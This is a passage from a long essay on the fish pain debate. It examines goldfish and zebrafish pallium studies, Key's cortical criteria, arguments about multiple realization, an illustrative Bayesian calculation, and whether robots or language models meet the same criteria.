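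This agrees with Hegarty and colleagues' gene data, although Ocaña and colleagues already knew those data when they made the comparison. If both groups are right, fish have something resembling a part of the cortex, but a part that matters more for navigation than for pain.

### A sensory relay that began in the midbrain

The supposed neocortex of fish also receives its signals by an unusual route. In mammals, one visual pathway runs from the eye to the superior colliculus in the midbrain, then to the thalamus, then to the visual cortex. In zebrafish, signals go from the eye to the optic tectum, the fish's version of the superior colliculus, then to the preglomerular complex, then to Dl. The pathways look alike, and some anatomists have concluded that the preglomerular complex is the fish's version of the sensory thalamus.

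Bloch and colleagues tested this by tracing where its cells come from. They used zebrafish with an added gene that makes cells glow red. At 24 hours after fertilisation, they gave the embryos a drug that switches the gene on only in cells at the boundary between the midbrain and the hindbrain. Those cells and their descendants stay red. The adult fish had red cells throughout the preglomerular complex. The mammalian thalamus develops from the forebrain, so Bloch and colleagues concluded that the preglomerular complex as a whole is not homologous to it, and that the two visual pathways evolved separately.

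They also checked the cells that send fibres to the pallium, which matter most for this argument. These cells glow green in another line of zebrafish, and when the researchers crossed the two lines, they found cells with both colours. So at least some, though not necessarily all, of the cells that relay vision to Dl come from the midbrain region. The researchers did not study the signals from an injury.

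The ancestral pathway is hard to infer from other living vertebrates because their pathways differ. In amphibians, sensory signals from the thalamus go mostly to the subpallium. Lampreys, which branched off much earlier, have a pathway more like a mammal's. The review *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* describes how signals from a lamprey's eye reach its pallium through the thalamus and keep their spatial order. The common ancestor of living vertebrates may therefore already have had a spatially ordered visual pathway through the thalamus, and teleosts may have added or substituted another pathway later.

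The relay's separate origin weakens the case that the sensory parts of the fish pallium evolved from the same ancestral region as the neocortex, since similar wiring was one of the main arguments for it. They could still share that origin, because an old region can acquire a new source of signals. More relevant to the question of pain, a cluster of midbrain cells in fish evolved to do a job that the thalamus does in mammals.

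### Responses to injury in the telencephalon

A fish with a suitable pallium could still not feel an injury if the signal never reached the pallium. In 2005 Rebecca Dunlop and Peter Laming found neural responses to touch and to noxious stimuli in the spinal cord, cerebellum, optic tectum and telencephalon of goldfish and trout. In *Somatosensory evoked potentials in the telencephalon of Atlantic salmon* (2007), Nordgreen and colleagues described anaesthetising 11 salmon, opening their skulls and passing electric currents through the base of the tail. They found a change in the telencephalon's electrical activity that always followed the current after the same delay.

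*Evoked potentials in the Atlantic cod* describes a less invasive method, used on 15 fish. The responses to tail shocks of 2 to 20 milliamps varied with the strength of the shock. They also included components that the earlier experiments had not revealed and that may have come from several parts of the brain.

An electric current excites nerve fibres directly, whether or not they come from nociceptors. A stronger current excites more fibres, so a larger brain response could reflect more signals from nociceptors or just more signals overall. The salmon were also unconscious when their brains responded, so a response in the telencephalon cannot by itself be a sign of feeling. This doesn't show that fish lack pain, since the sensory cortex of an anaesthetised person can also respond to stimulation.

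Key objected that the earlier researchers had not identified which part of the telencephalon responded. Ocaña and colleagues have now largely answered this objection for goldfish. They opened the skull under anaesthetic and applied a dye whose glow changes with the voltage across a cell's membrane. They then let the fish wake up, paralysed it with a drug, and filmed the surface of one side of the telencephalon at 200 frames a second.

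Ocaña and colleagues gave four goldfish shocks of 1 to 5 milliamps near the dorsal fin. Dm4, at the back of Dm, responded to all the shocks, and more strongly to stronger ones. Dm2, further forward, responded only to the stronger shocks. The researchers suggest that Dm4 registers what the stimulus is and where it is, while Dm2 has more to do with how bad or urgent it is. That would resemble the division in people between the sensory side of pain and its unpleasantness.

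The evidence for this division is suggestive but thin. In another experiment in the same paper, Dm2 also responded to a brief touch that the researchers describe as mild, though more weakly and briefly than Dm4 did. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that Dm2 responds only to intense stimulation. Even if that statement is correct, Dm2 could be signalling alarm or importance without any unpleasant feeling. The supporting evidence that Dm2 takes part in learning to avoid a place comes from the same laboratory's doctoral theses, which the researchers list as unpublished. Two of the researchers, Cosme Salas and Fernando Rodríguez, also co-wrote the review by Rey Planellas and colleagues.

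That review cites work by Wolkers and colleagues suggesting that Dm can adjust a fish's reactions to injury. As with morphine in rats, a region that turns pain up or down isn't necessarily the region that produces it.

### Key's claims about layers, maps and repeated circuits

Key's three main claims about the fish pallium, that it lacks layers, topographic maps and fine repeated circuits, have held up to different degrees since 2014.

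He is right that no fish has a six-layered sheet like the neocortex, and Hegarty and colleagues agree. But parts of the fish pallium are more orderly than a loose scatter of cells. Ocaña and colleagues report that the cells of Dm4, an area of the goldfish pallium that responds to touch, form several "layer-like structures". They did not trace the connections between these structures, so nobody knows whether signals pass through them in sequence, as they do in the cortex.

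Of these claims, the one that the fish pallium lacks sensory maps has the strongest evidence against it. Ocaña and colleagues touched goldfish at points from near the head to near the tail, and the strongest activity appeared further from the brain's midline as the touches moved toward the tail. Sound showed a similar arrangement, with low notes closest to the midline and high notes further out. In Dm3, just in front of Dm4, salt, sugar, acid and bitter quinine each produced activity in a slightly different place. They call this the first direct evidence of topographic sensory maps in the pallium of a teleost.

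These maps are coarse. Each map comes from six fish, or two groups of six for taste, and the areas for neighbouring points overlap heavily. The touch map covers only one line along the flank, so it could not show whether the fish's back and belly have separate places. It was also made with a harmless probe, and a separate map of painful stimuli would be more relevant to Key's argument. A flash of light activated a small, well-defined part of Dl, but the researchers did not test whether different parts of the visual field activate different spots. Still, Key wrote that sensory information spreads diffusely across the fish's dorsal pallium, and it plainly does not do so in the regions of the goldfish pallium that the camera could see.

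Key's own criterion accepts functional equivalents, so maps in Dm should count even if he was writing about a different part of the pallium, the one he considers homologous to the neocortex. Key and Ocaña and colleagues also draw opposite conclusions from some of the same older research, including recordings from an African electric fish. Key took it as evidence of diffuse processing, while Ocaña and colleagues took it as an early hint of separate areas for the different senses.

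The maps are also relevant to Feinberg and Mallatt's view, which locates the conscious images of fish in the optic tectum and holds that the main site of consciousness shifted to the pallium during the evolution of reptiles, birds and mammals. If goldfish have maps of the body in the pallium, that shift may have begun earlier than Feinberg and Mallatt thought, or similar maps may have evolved more than once.

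Electric fish provide the best evidence about the fine circuits of the fish pallium. These fish sense objects by detecting distortions in a weak electric field they produce, and some species have an unusually elaborate pallium. In 2016 Trinh, Maler and colleagues injected tracers into Dl in one such species, the brown ghost knifefish, to see which cells were connected. The connections ran sideways within narrow, overlapping layers and up and down in columns about a tenth of a millimetre wide. The researchers called these layers and columns cryptic because the cells look randomly scattered under ordinary stains.

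Key said there was no evidence for this kind of circuit. However, the connections between depths ran mainly from the surface inwards, and Key's account of the cortex needs a loop. It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to trout or goldfish. Ocaña and colleagues warn that the elaborate pallium of electric fish makes it hard to generalise from them. But Key cannot easily dismiss electric fish as too specialised, because he relied partly on them when he denied that the fish pallium has maps.

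The goldfish recordings were too coarse and too shallow to show whether the pallium contains repeated circuits. Each pixel covered about 0.05 millimetres of brain, and the researchers averaged blocks of five by five pixels. This would have blurred together features smaller than about a quarter of a millimetre, including anything the size of a mammal's minicolumns. The dye also reached only the top 0.4 millimetres or so of the pallium and missed most of Dc, which may carry much of the pallium's output.

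### What a match would settle

Zebrafish may have a region that shares an origin with the neocortex but works differently. *Neurotrophins Time Point Intervention after Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a region of the zebrafish pallium that corresponds in position to the neocortex but lacks sensory areas supplied by a relay like the mammalian thalamus. Some who believe that fish feel pain have overlooked this possibility. Rey Planellas and colleagues, for example, call the pallium the homologue of the cerebral cortex and say that it could therefore play a central role in fish pain. The whole fish pallium is homologous to the whole mammalian pallium, which gives rise to the hippocampus and part of the amygdala as well as the neocortex. This shared origin is therefore weak evidence that any part of a fish's brain plays the role that the cortex plays in human pain.

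Birds and reptiles have a brain region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, which many researchers now think shares its origin with the mammalian amygdala and not with the neocortex. In songbirds, the ridge contains two of the regions used for singing, and Key counts the organisation of the song system as evidence that birds are conscious. If the ridge's origin does not disqualify birds, Key cannot disqualify fish just because the fish region Dm descends from the same tissue as the amygdala. He would have to show that Dm lacks the organisation that consciousness requires.

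Ocaña and colleagues think the organisation of Dm is closest to that of a group of cortical regions that includes the insula. Like the insula, Dm3 and Dm4 receive taste, touch and some sound, as well as signals from inside the body, in areas that partly overlap. The researchers compare Dm2 with the amygdala, the anterior cingulate and part of the prefrontal cortex. They leave open whether the resemblance is inherited from a common ancestor.

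This comparison is a bigger problem for Rose than for Key. Rose says that fish have no functional equivalent of the regions behind the unpleasantness of pain, but if Ocaña and colleagues are right, fish have at least a candidate. However, Roger could suffer with almost no insula or anterior cingulate, so whether fish have similar regions may not determine whether they can feel pain.

Anatomical maps also do not show whether the fish pallium amplifies and combines signals, which both Key and some of his opponents require for pain. Dm1, at the front of Dm, might be a good place to look. It responded to none of the stimuli Ocaña and colleagues tried, and earlier tracing studies found that the front of the pallium has few direct sensory inputs but many connections with the pallium's other parts. Researchers could also record from several zones at once and test whether activity in Dm2 changes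 the later response in Dm4. Such a change would be evidence of a loop.

Researchers could also silence Dm2 in goldfish that have learned to weigh shocks against food. If the fish still darted away from each shock but no longer gave up any food to avoid the next one, that would resemble the indifference to pain that some people report after frontal or cingulate surgery. The researchers would first have to rule out that the goldfish had only forgotten where the shocks happened, since damage to Dm also impairs learned avoidance.

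## Whether pain can be built in more than one way

Many of Key's critics think that fish may not need the counterpart of the cortex that anatomists have looked for. They are willing to accept that people need a cortex to feel pain, but they think a fish could feel pain through a different mechanism. The philosopher Matthias Michel found versions of this reply in eight of the forty commentaries on Key's 2016 paper. He argues in *Fish and Microchips* that the reply cannot show that fish feel pain and that Key's side cannot refute it.

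### One state, several mechanisms

The reply relies on multiple realization, which Michel explains with corkscrews. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew work differently, but both are corkscrews because both remove corks.

Hilary Putnam introduced the idea that pain can be built in more than one way into the philosophy of mind in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. He was arguing against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. If that theory were true, pain would have to be the same physical state in people, birds, reptiles, octopuses and anything else that can feel it, which Putnam thought almost certainly false. But he took it as reasonable that all these animals feel pain. His argument cannot settle whether fish do, because it starts from animals already accepted as feeling pain.

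David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain could be one physical state in people and another in molluscs, just as "the winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. A critic of Key can therefore accept all his findings about human pain and still deny that they apply to trout.

Many philosophers who accept multiple realization are functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever state bodily damage causes that makes a creature want relief, believe it is in pain and try to get away, regardless of the tissue involved. Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Pain in parallel*, similarly suggests that an animal species may feel pain even if it lacks the wiring behind pain in another species. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adds that fish pain, if it exists, is probably different in quality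 from human pain and less varied.

In a 2018 commentary, Manzotti goes much further, suggesting that very different neural structures may produce the same type of pain and that nearly identical structures may produce different types. People who argue that fish feel pain do not need the second suggestion, which, if true, would make brain anatomy a poor guide even to whether two people feel the same thing.

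### Feathers, wings and sea slugs

Manzotti remarked that bats fly without feathers, and Key responded by asking for the mechanism. Key developed this response with the philosopher Deborah Brown in 2021.

Brown and Key argue that the flight analogies work only because "flying" is a loose word that also covers tennis balls and arrows. Under a more exact definition, such as producing lift, all animals that fly share a basic wing design, with or without feathers. They accept that multiple realization is "highly likely at some level of analysis" but object to people who assume it at every level.

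Brown and Key use the example of two sea slugs, *Dendronotus* and *Melibe*, which swim by bending from side to side. *Dendronotus* produces the rhythm with two pairs of nerve cells. *Melibe* uses the same two pairs and two more, and the connections between the shared cells differ. But in both slugs, cells on each side of the body inhibit cells on the other side, so one side relaxes while the other contracts. When researchers block this crossed inhibition, the rhythm stops. Brown and Key conclude that the rhythm requires crossed inhibition, though the number of cells can vary. They also conclude that pain probably has a similar core mechanism that any animal must have to feel it.

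This is a better answer than demanding a mechanism, because it explains what kind of likeness to look for. But researchers could find the slugs' common core only because they could see both slugs swimming. Biologists likewise found the common wing design by comparing animals they already knew could fly. Someone who had studied only birds might have listed feathers as a requirement for flight. Key based his list of requirements for pain on the mammalian cortex, mostly the human one. Some of them may be essential to pain and others particular to mammals, and studying more human brains will not necessarily show which are which.

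### A frog without a head

Michel's main objection to multiple realization is that it seems to let far too many creatures count as feeling pain. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger showed that decapitated frogs still behave as if they had purposes. If an experimenter puts a drop of acid on such a frog's thigh, the frog tries to rub it off with the foot on that side. If the experimenter cuts off that foot and reapplies the acid, the frog tries with the stump, fails, seems to hesitate, and then uses the other foot.

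Pflüger and George Henry Lewes concluded from the behavior of brainless frogs that a spinal cord can be conscious. David Ferrier and Thomas Huxley thought the frogs' behavior showed only how much a body can do without consciousness. Ferrier's argument had the same form as Key's. He reasoned that consciousness needs a brain and the frog has none, so the frog is not conscious. One could defend the frog as people now defend fish, by replying that its spinal cord might produce consciousness in some other way.

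The frogs are also a problem for Allen's test of flexible learning, which is whether an animal switches to a different movement when the usual one fails. Pflüger's frogs switched feet without having learned anything. Another nineteenth-century report, even more striking, describes brainless frogs that swam down and out from under an upturned jar to reach the surface. That report would need checking, because a frog that had kept its brainstem would not show what a spinal cord can do alone.

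Michel then applies the argument to the paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. It backs away from strong salt solution or acid and swims off in another direction, and it can defend itself by releasing small threads. Hardly anyone thinks it is in pain, but if pain can arise in ways nobody yet knows about, it is hard to say why a paramecium could not have it.

### The circle in the search for a limit

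The obvious solution is to put a limit on multiple realization, for example that only creatures with brains can feel pain. Fish would pass, and headless frogs and paramecia would fail. Michel asks how anyone could justify this limit, and his argument runs:

1. To separate plausible from implausible cases, we need a condition that every conscious creature must meet, such as having a brain.
2. To test a condition of this kind, we must check whether all conscious creatures meet it.
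3. For each creature we examine, we therefore need to know both whether it meets the condition and whether it is conscious.
4. But whether the creature is conscious is exactly what we are trying to find out.
5. So we cannot find the limit.

If someone proposes that pain requires a brain because this gives the right answers about fish and frogs, Michel thinks they have only stipulated those answers. A sceptic could propose that pain requires a cortex for the same sort of reason.

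He thinks the same circle stops anyone from showing that pain is multiply realized. He draws on Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, two prominent critics of the thesis. Their paper *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023) summarises the standard argument, which is that mental states are not brain states because very different physical systems can have the same mental states. In an earlier book, they asked why anyone should believe that premise without actual examples. An example for pain would be a creature that feels pain with a brain quite unlike ours, and to recognise one we would already have to know that it feels pain.

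If Michel is right, the sceptics have a problem too. He writes that sharks do not have nociceptors and treats this as a reason to discount their pain-like behaviour. But by his own argument, nobody could show that nociceptors are necessary for pain in every animal without first knowing whether sharks feel it. The evidence that sharks lack nociceptors has also weakened since he wrote, with the discovery of nociceptor-like cells in skate embryos.

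### What a functional definition would change

Michel traces the problem to how we define nociception and pain. Nociception is defined by its function, meaning the stimuli that trigger it and the reactions it triggers, so scientists can look for it in any animal. Pain is defined by how it feels, and nobody has yet shown that having a feeling is just performing some function. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining feelings in terms of functions the hard problem of consciousness.

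A corkscrew is easy to identify because it is defined by its function, removing corks. If researchers found a function that pain performs and mere nociception does not, and showed that pain consists in performing it, they could look for that function in fish. Michel thinks that defenders of fish pain would then have to show that fish perform the function without a neocortex. They would also have to show that headless frogs do not perform it, or accept that the frogs feel pain.

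Whether fish feel pain would then depend largely on which function defines it. The functionalist definition above includes believing that one is in pain. If that belief is essential, fish probably don't feel pain, for reasons close to Derbyshire's. If pain is whatever makes an animal give up something it wants in order to avoid further injury, the goldfish that fed less when the shocks were stronger look like good candidates, and the headless frogs do not, at least on the evidence of the acid experiments.

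In *Consciousness doesn't do that* (January 2026), Michel asks which mental functions require consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), objects to one of the paper's central claims but recommends it to anyone tempted to argue that animals capable of learning across a gap must be conscious because such learning goes with consciousness in people. Shriver and Allen both appeal to this kind of learning. So the route Michel left open in his fish paper is still open, but one of the most popular candidates for the function is in doubt.

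### When a missing structure counts as evidence

Brown and Key want to stop defenders of fish pain from using multiple realization to dismiss every anatomical finding. They think people apply the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" far too freely. Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent if we would probably have found it had it been there. If you look carefully for your keys on the bookshelf and don't see them, you can reasonably conclude that they are not there. Astronomers who searched for Vulcan, a planet that was supposed to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, were right to give up on it. But failing to see a storm on Jupiter tonight proves little, because we would probably not see one even if it were there.

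So a failed search is good evidence only if a thorough search would probably have succeeded had the thing existed. Applied to fish, the argument is:

1. If fish felt pain, careful investigation would very probably find circuits that could carry out the computations pain requires.
2. Careful investigation has not found such circuits.
3. So fish very probably do not feel pain.

Brown and Key say they are defending only the form of this argument, and that its premises are a matter for experiment. The form is sound enough. If the first premise gives a high probability and the second is well supported, the conclusion becomes more likely, though how likely also depends on how plausible fish pain was to begin with.

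Both premises are open to challenge. Researchers know what some pain circuits look like in mammals, but they might not recognize one in a fish if it were built differently. Brown and Key try to avoid this problem by looking for computations instead of particular tissues. They suggest that pain needs separate regions to process its strength, quality, unpleasantness, motivational value and location, with connections running between them in both directions. This is a reasonable place to start, but the evidence that pain needs all of these comes from people, and Michel asks why it should hold for anything else.

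The second premise depends on how thoroughly anatomists have searched the fish brain. Brown and Key thought that its anatomy had been described well, but five years later Ocaña and colleagues found sensory maps in the goldfish pallium. The earlier search had therefore missed something that Key himself considers relevant, although the maps do not show that goldfish have the circuits for pain.

Brown and Key also argue that the pallium cannot be where fish feel pain, because fish still avoid shocks without one. But the goldfish study they cite removed only parts of the pallium, and even if avoidance had survived intact, that would not rule out the pallium as a source of pain.

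### A few possible routes

Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, who argue that all vertebrates are conscious, offer a limited version of multiple realization. Their 2021 paper, *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, adopts Shapiro's earlier idea that a demanding job can be done in only a few ways. Oil companies, for example, drill through rock with just two basic types of drill bit, because other designs would be too slow or wear out too soon. If consciousness is similarly demanding, evolution will have found only a handful of ways to produce it, and these will resemble one another.

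One account counts an animal as conscious if it builds detailed maps of the world from several senses and can learn in complex ways from reward and punishment. By these criteria, only vertebrates (including fish), arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) qualify, while a headless frog and a paramecium do not. The last common ancestor of the three groups had no brain, so on this account each group must have become conscious separately. Yet all three have image-forming eyes, large memory regions and brains with many specialised parts.

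Mallatt and Feinberg call the two criteria assumptions, and Michel would ask how anyone could test them. They also chose the three groups of animals for having sensory maps and learning well, so some of the resemblance between the groups, such as their shared maps and memory regions, is to be expected. Their account shows that someone can accept multiple realization without believing that paramecia are conscious, which answers the charge that the idea has no natural stopping point, but it gives much less reason to think that they have put the limit in the right place.

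Their best example of one job done in two ways is the escape signal. A squid's signal travels fast because the nerve fibre is very wide, 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The corresponding fibre in a fish is less than a tenth of a millimetre wide, and its signal travels fast because the fibre is coated in myelin. Brown and Key could say that both fibres carry the same kind of electrical pulse, so they are alike at a more basic level. Both descriptions are correct, and the dispute is about which one matters.

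Polger and Shapiro hold that birds and mammals share a basic circuit in the pallium, so their mental abilities do not count as multiply realized, or built in more than one way. Mallatt and Feinberg answer that the shared circuit has only three kinds of cell and that even lampreys have it, so it cannot explain what is special about either group. They are impressed by a 2020 experiment in which crows reported whether they had seen a stimulus while researchers recorded from single nerve cells. The activity of some cells matched the crows' reports, as it does in primates. This may be the closest we have to an example of conscious experience in a brain without a neocortex, but it concerns sight, not pain, and a determined sceptic could say that the crows reported without experiencing anything.

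### Whether the circle can be broken

Michel's second step requires a check on all conscious creatures, but scientists usually start with the cases where they can get an answer. People can say whether they felt an injury, so researchers can compare injuries that people feel with injuries that they do not. A person's paralysed leg pulls away from a laser pulse that the person never feels. The spinal cord can therefore organise a useful response without causing any pain that the person can report. This is a reason to doubt that the headless frog is in pain, without first assuming which animals are conscious.

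A disconnected spinal cord might conceivably feel something by itself, but taking that possibility seriously would mean worrying about every unfelt process in the human body, and the problem would no longer be specific to animals.

The philosopher Sasaki (佐々木 2025), in *非ヒト動物の痛みをめぐって* ("On the pain of non-human animals"), considers a similar solution. We could begin with animals that are more likely to be conscious than fish, and argue from them to fish. Sasaki objects that we would then need a reason to believe that those animals are conscious, and so on, so the real problem may be a regress rather than a circle. But the regress can end with people, who can tell us that they are conscious. The argument then runs from people to monkeys, from monkeys to rats and from rats to fish. It gets weaker at each step as the animals become less like us, but it still gives some reason to think that fish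 are conscious.

Sasaki argues that the critics of fish pain face this problem too. If they accept only evidence from creatures that can describe their feelings, they have to stop attributing pain to any non-human animal, including dogs. If they accept that dogs feel pain because dogs resemble us, they are relying on the same kind of inference as their opponents and have to explain why it doesn't extend to fish. The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes the first option. He thinks that we can tie consciousness only to the human version of the brain system that produces it, and that there may be no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious. Key accepts pain in rats, so he takes the second.

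Michel's use of the frog also raises a difficulty. He grants that when an animal behaves as if it were in pain, and there is no defeater, the most rational explanation is that it is in pain. He then argues that multiple realization makes defeaters impossible to establish. Together these claims seem to imply that we should believe in fish pain, and Michel avoids this conclusion partly because the same reasoning would apply to the frog. But the frog is an objection only if we have some reason to think that it feels nothing, and that reason can help set a limit on what can realize pain.

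So the argument is not viciously circular, but that is not enough to show that fish feel pain. Inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, works well when rival hypotheses predict different things. Pain and unfelt nociception can both explain why the trout injected with acid ignored a strange object. The paralysed leg is a human example of something similar to what the frog does, but nobody has a comparable human example of unfelt processing that makes someone give up food, tolerate a place they dislike to get a drug, and remember where the drug was.

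### An illustrative calculation

It may help to put numbers on this. The ones below are made up to show how the reasoning works and are not estimates.

Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident in the sceptical claim that pain needs a cortex or an equivalent and that fish have neither. If the claim is true, fish feel no pain, so this person's credence in fish pain can be at most 40 per cent. Reaching 40 per cent would require certainty that fish feel pain if the claim is false. If they think there is a 70 per cent chance of pain in that case, their credence is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 per cent.

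The 60 per cent combines two beliefs. They might be 75 per cent confident that pain needs a cortex or an equivalent, and, if so, 80 per cent confident that fish lack both (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). Different evidence bears on each:

- **Whether fish lack an equivalent.** Recordings that showed loops between areas of the goldfish pallium that respond to shocks should lower the 80 per cent. If it fell to 50, the sceptical claim would fall to 37.5 per cent and the ceiling on fish pain would rise to 62.5. A careful search that found no loops should push the other way.
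- **Whether pain needs one at all.** A person with almost no working cortex who could still describe a pain would lower the 75 per cent a great deal. Roger lowers it only slightly, because he has plenty of cortex left. Children born without most of theirs would be better evidence if they could tell us what they feel.

Behaviour can move the 60 per cent as well. Imagine that researchers repeat the experiment in which injured zebrafish went to a painkiller, and that the fish later return to the chamber where they got relief, even though it no longer contains the drug. Suppose the chance of this result is 90 per cent if fish feel pain and 30 per cent if they do not. By Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, people who started with different opinions should change them as follows:

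| Confidence in the sceptical claim: before | After | Credence in fish pain: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 28% | 54% |
| 95% | 89% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment doesn't test the anatomical claim directly, but it lowers confidence in it, because the claim made the result less likely. Michel thinks no evidence could persuade Key's side that pain is multiply realizable. In this example, that is strictly true only of someone who is certain of the anatomical claim, though someone who starts at 95 per cent confidence would need several independent results of this strength to change their mind.

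The most important figure is the 30 per cent chance that a fish without feelings would return to the chamber. A sceptic may say that such a fish would be just as likely to return as one with feelings, and raise the figure to 90. The result would then be no evidence either way, and nobody in the table should change their estimate. Researchers can investigate this without knowing whether fish are conscious, for instance by testing whether people learn to prefer a place because of pain relief when they are aware of neither the pain nor the relief. If people can do that easily, the sceptic is right to raise the figure. If they cannot, the sceptic needs another reason to think that a fish could.

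## What the same criteria say about machines

We can also look at machines to find out whether a zebrafish could seek out a painkiller without feeling anything. If a machine did what an injured fish does and felt nothing, the behaviour would not be proof of pain. Antonio Chella, a robotics researcher at the University of Palermo, brought machines into the dispute in 2016 with a short commentary on Key's paper.

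### Robot fish

Engineers model the bodies and movements of robot fish on those of real fish. These robots typically follow simple rules that link sensors to motors, such as turning away from a nearby wall, and depend heavily on how the body interacts with the water. Chella (2016), in *Robot fish do not need sentience*, finds it difficult to explain what feeling would add to such a robot, and suggests that real fish may not need conscious processing either.

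Key welcomed the comparison but noted Chella's caution that robot fish are not real fish. He also cited computer models of the human brain that can do tasks involving memory, vision and reasoning. If we assume that these simulations are not conscious, he argued, then complex behaviour can occur without awareness.

Key's assumption that these machines are unconscious is easy to accept for a robot fish but harder for a simulated brain. He chose the brain models because they process information much as brains do, and he holds that a circuit's structure determines what it can do. Existing models are crude, but one that copied the circuits of the cortex closely enough would presumably amplify and integrate signals as the cortex does. Key's own criteria would then give him no reason to assume it was unconscious.

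We also can't learn from robots how a fish produces its behaviour. A calculator multiplies without awareness, but a person multiplying 17 by 6 in her head is usually aware of doing it.

Learning programs are a better comparison with injured fish than swimming robots are. Programmers can easily write software that gains or loses points for its actions and learns to return to a place where its losses stopped, or to accept a small loss for a large gain. Hardly anyone thinks such software suffers. A sceptic could therefore reasonably raise the made-up calculation's 30 per cent chance that a fish without feelings would return to the chamber where it got relief. How far to raise it is unclear, because the software shows only that this kind of learning is possible without feeling, and a fish's brain may work differently.

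Pentti Haikonen, who has written several books on conscious machines, thinks Key assumes too much about what pain requires. *On the sentience of fish* (Haikonen, 2016) points out that the cortical regions Key relies on are also active when people are not in pain. Those regions might process the consequences of pain while another mechanism generates the feeling. Nobody knows what that mechanism is, so it could be simple enough to fit in a fish's brain.

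Haikonen doesn't apply this point to robots in his commentary, but it applies to them too. If the mechanism is simple, engineers might build it without realising. That is no reason to think they have, but Chella and Key assume that robots feel nothing, and the possibility makes that assumption less secure than they need it to be.

### A robot that moans and runs away

Michel imagines a robot that responds to damage only by moaning and shouting, protecting the damaged part, and running away. He thinks it would be irrational to conclude that the robot is in pain, because it has no brain "or anything resembling a brain". The missing brain defeats the behavioral evidence for pain, as Key thinks the missing cortex does in fish.

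Michel is surely right about the robot, but his reason is open to the circularity objection he raises against everybody else, since somebody could ask how he knows that pain needs a brain. A better reason is that we know why the robot moans. Michel thinks similar behaviour usually justifies inferring pain because a common cause is the simplest explanation. But the robot moans because a programmer decided that it should, and we can know this without knowing what pain requires.

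He would accept "something that functions like a brain" in place of a brain. The simple robot has neither, but a more complicated machine might meet his condition.

### Four criteria applied to five cases

People in the fish debate rely on at least four different criteria, often without separating them:

- **Shared tissue.** The creature's nervous system descends from the same ancestral structures as the parts of ours that are involved in pain.
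- **Cortex-like circuits.** Its circuits are organised like those of the cortex, whether or not they share an origin.
- **Function.** Something inside it does the job that pain does in people, such as making harm count in its decisions, whatever it is made of.
- **Behaviour.** It acts as if it were in pain.

| | Shared tissue | Cortex-like circuits | Function | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Much of it | Uncertain | Probably in part | Yes |
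| Bird | Much of it | Mostly | Probably | Yes |
| Decapitated frog | Nerves and spinal cord only | No | Very little | In part |
| Michel's robot | None | No | No | Yes, by design |
| Current language model | None | In part | In part, but not for injury | In words only |

Trout and birds inherited nociceptors, a spinal cord, a brainstem, a thalamus and a pallium from ancestors they share with us, but neither has a neocortex. The frog had these parts too until the experimenter removed its head, leaving it with a spinal cord and the nerves that serve the body. The robot and the language model share no ancestors with us.

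It is uncertain whether trout have cortex-like circuits, because the best recordings come from other fish. Researchers have found coarse sensory maps in the goldfish pallium and fine columns in an electric fish's pallium, but not the loops that Key requires. He thinks birds have most of what is needed. The frog's spinal cord contains loops, but it receives nothing from the eyes, ears or mouth, so it cannot combine those senses with signals from the skin. The robot needs only a link from its damage sensors to its motors and loudspeaker. A language model has internal activity that many of its parts can use, but few loops.

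By the functional criterion, the trout does fairly well because the acid changed its breathing, feeding and response to a strange object. But the evidence that fish weigh harm against food comes from goldfish, and the evidence that they will enter an unpleasant place to get a painkiller comes from zebrafish. The bird does better, since Danbury and colleagues found in 2000 that lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did. In the frog, the acid signal directs the legs and little else. Damage to the robot triggers three fixed responses, and the robot makes no decisions that damage could affect. A language model can combine information flexibly, but it has no injuries to apply that ability to.

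Trout and birds react to injury and learn to avoid it. The decapitated frog wipes off acid and switches feet, but it cannot refuse food or avoid a place. The robot does everything Michel specified, so it acts more like a person in pain than the frog does. A language model can describe pain vividly, but it has no body to protect.

Anyone who relies on behaviour alone therefore has to accept that Michel's robot feels pain or find a reason to exclude it. The robot's lack of the nervous tissue that animals share with us is a good reason, but it leaves open how much of that tissue a creature needs. Merker and Devor would require only a brainstem, which a trout has and a headless frog does not.

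### Why Key's conditions do not exclude machines

In 2014 Key presented his anatomical list as requirements for phenomenal consciousness "in the vertebrate lineage", and in his reply to critics he again limited it to vertebrate nervous systems. His rule, which excludes pain in trout, therefore does not apply to robots. He also says that the features are necessary but not sufficient, so having all of them would not show that a machine feels pain.

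Key's restriction to vertebrates makes sense because he argues that they have kept the same structures for the same jobs, which is evidence only about animals with that history. But if octopuses or robots could feel pain through some unfamiliar mechanism, it is hard to see why being a vertebrate should rule this out for a trout.

Godfrey-Smith anticipates a defence of Key, that arthropods and molluscs might have their own basis for pain while vertebrates need what mammals have. He rejects it because work on invertebrates shows that quite different nervous systems can produce complicated responses to injury, and he thinks that being a vertebrate does not settle whether a fish has another way of producing them.

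To exclude machines by Key's standards, one has to look beyond his anatomical list to the two processes he thinks consciousness requires, amplification and global integration. Both are things that happen to information, so software might be able to carry them out.

### Global integration in a language model

When Key denied that the fish midbrain could produce consciousness, he cited work by Bernard Baars on the pathways that bind information together. Baars originated global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors working separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" where they can all use it. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to what Key's demand for integration would mean in a machine.

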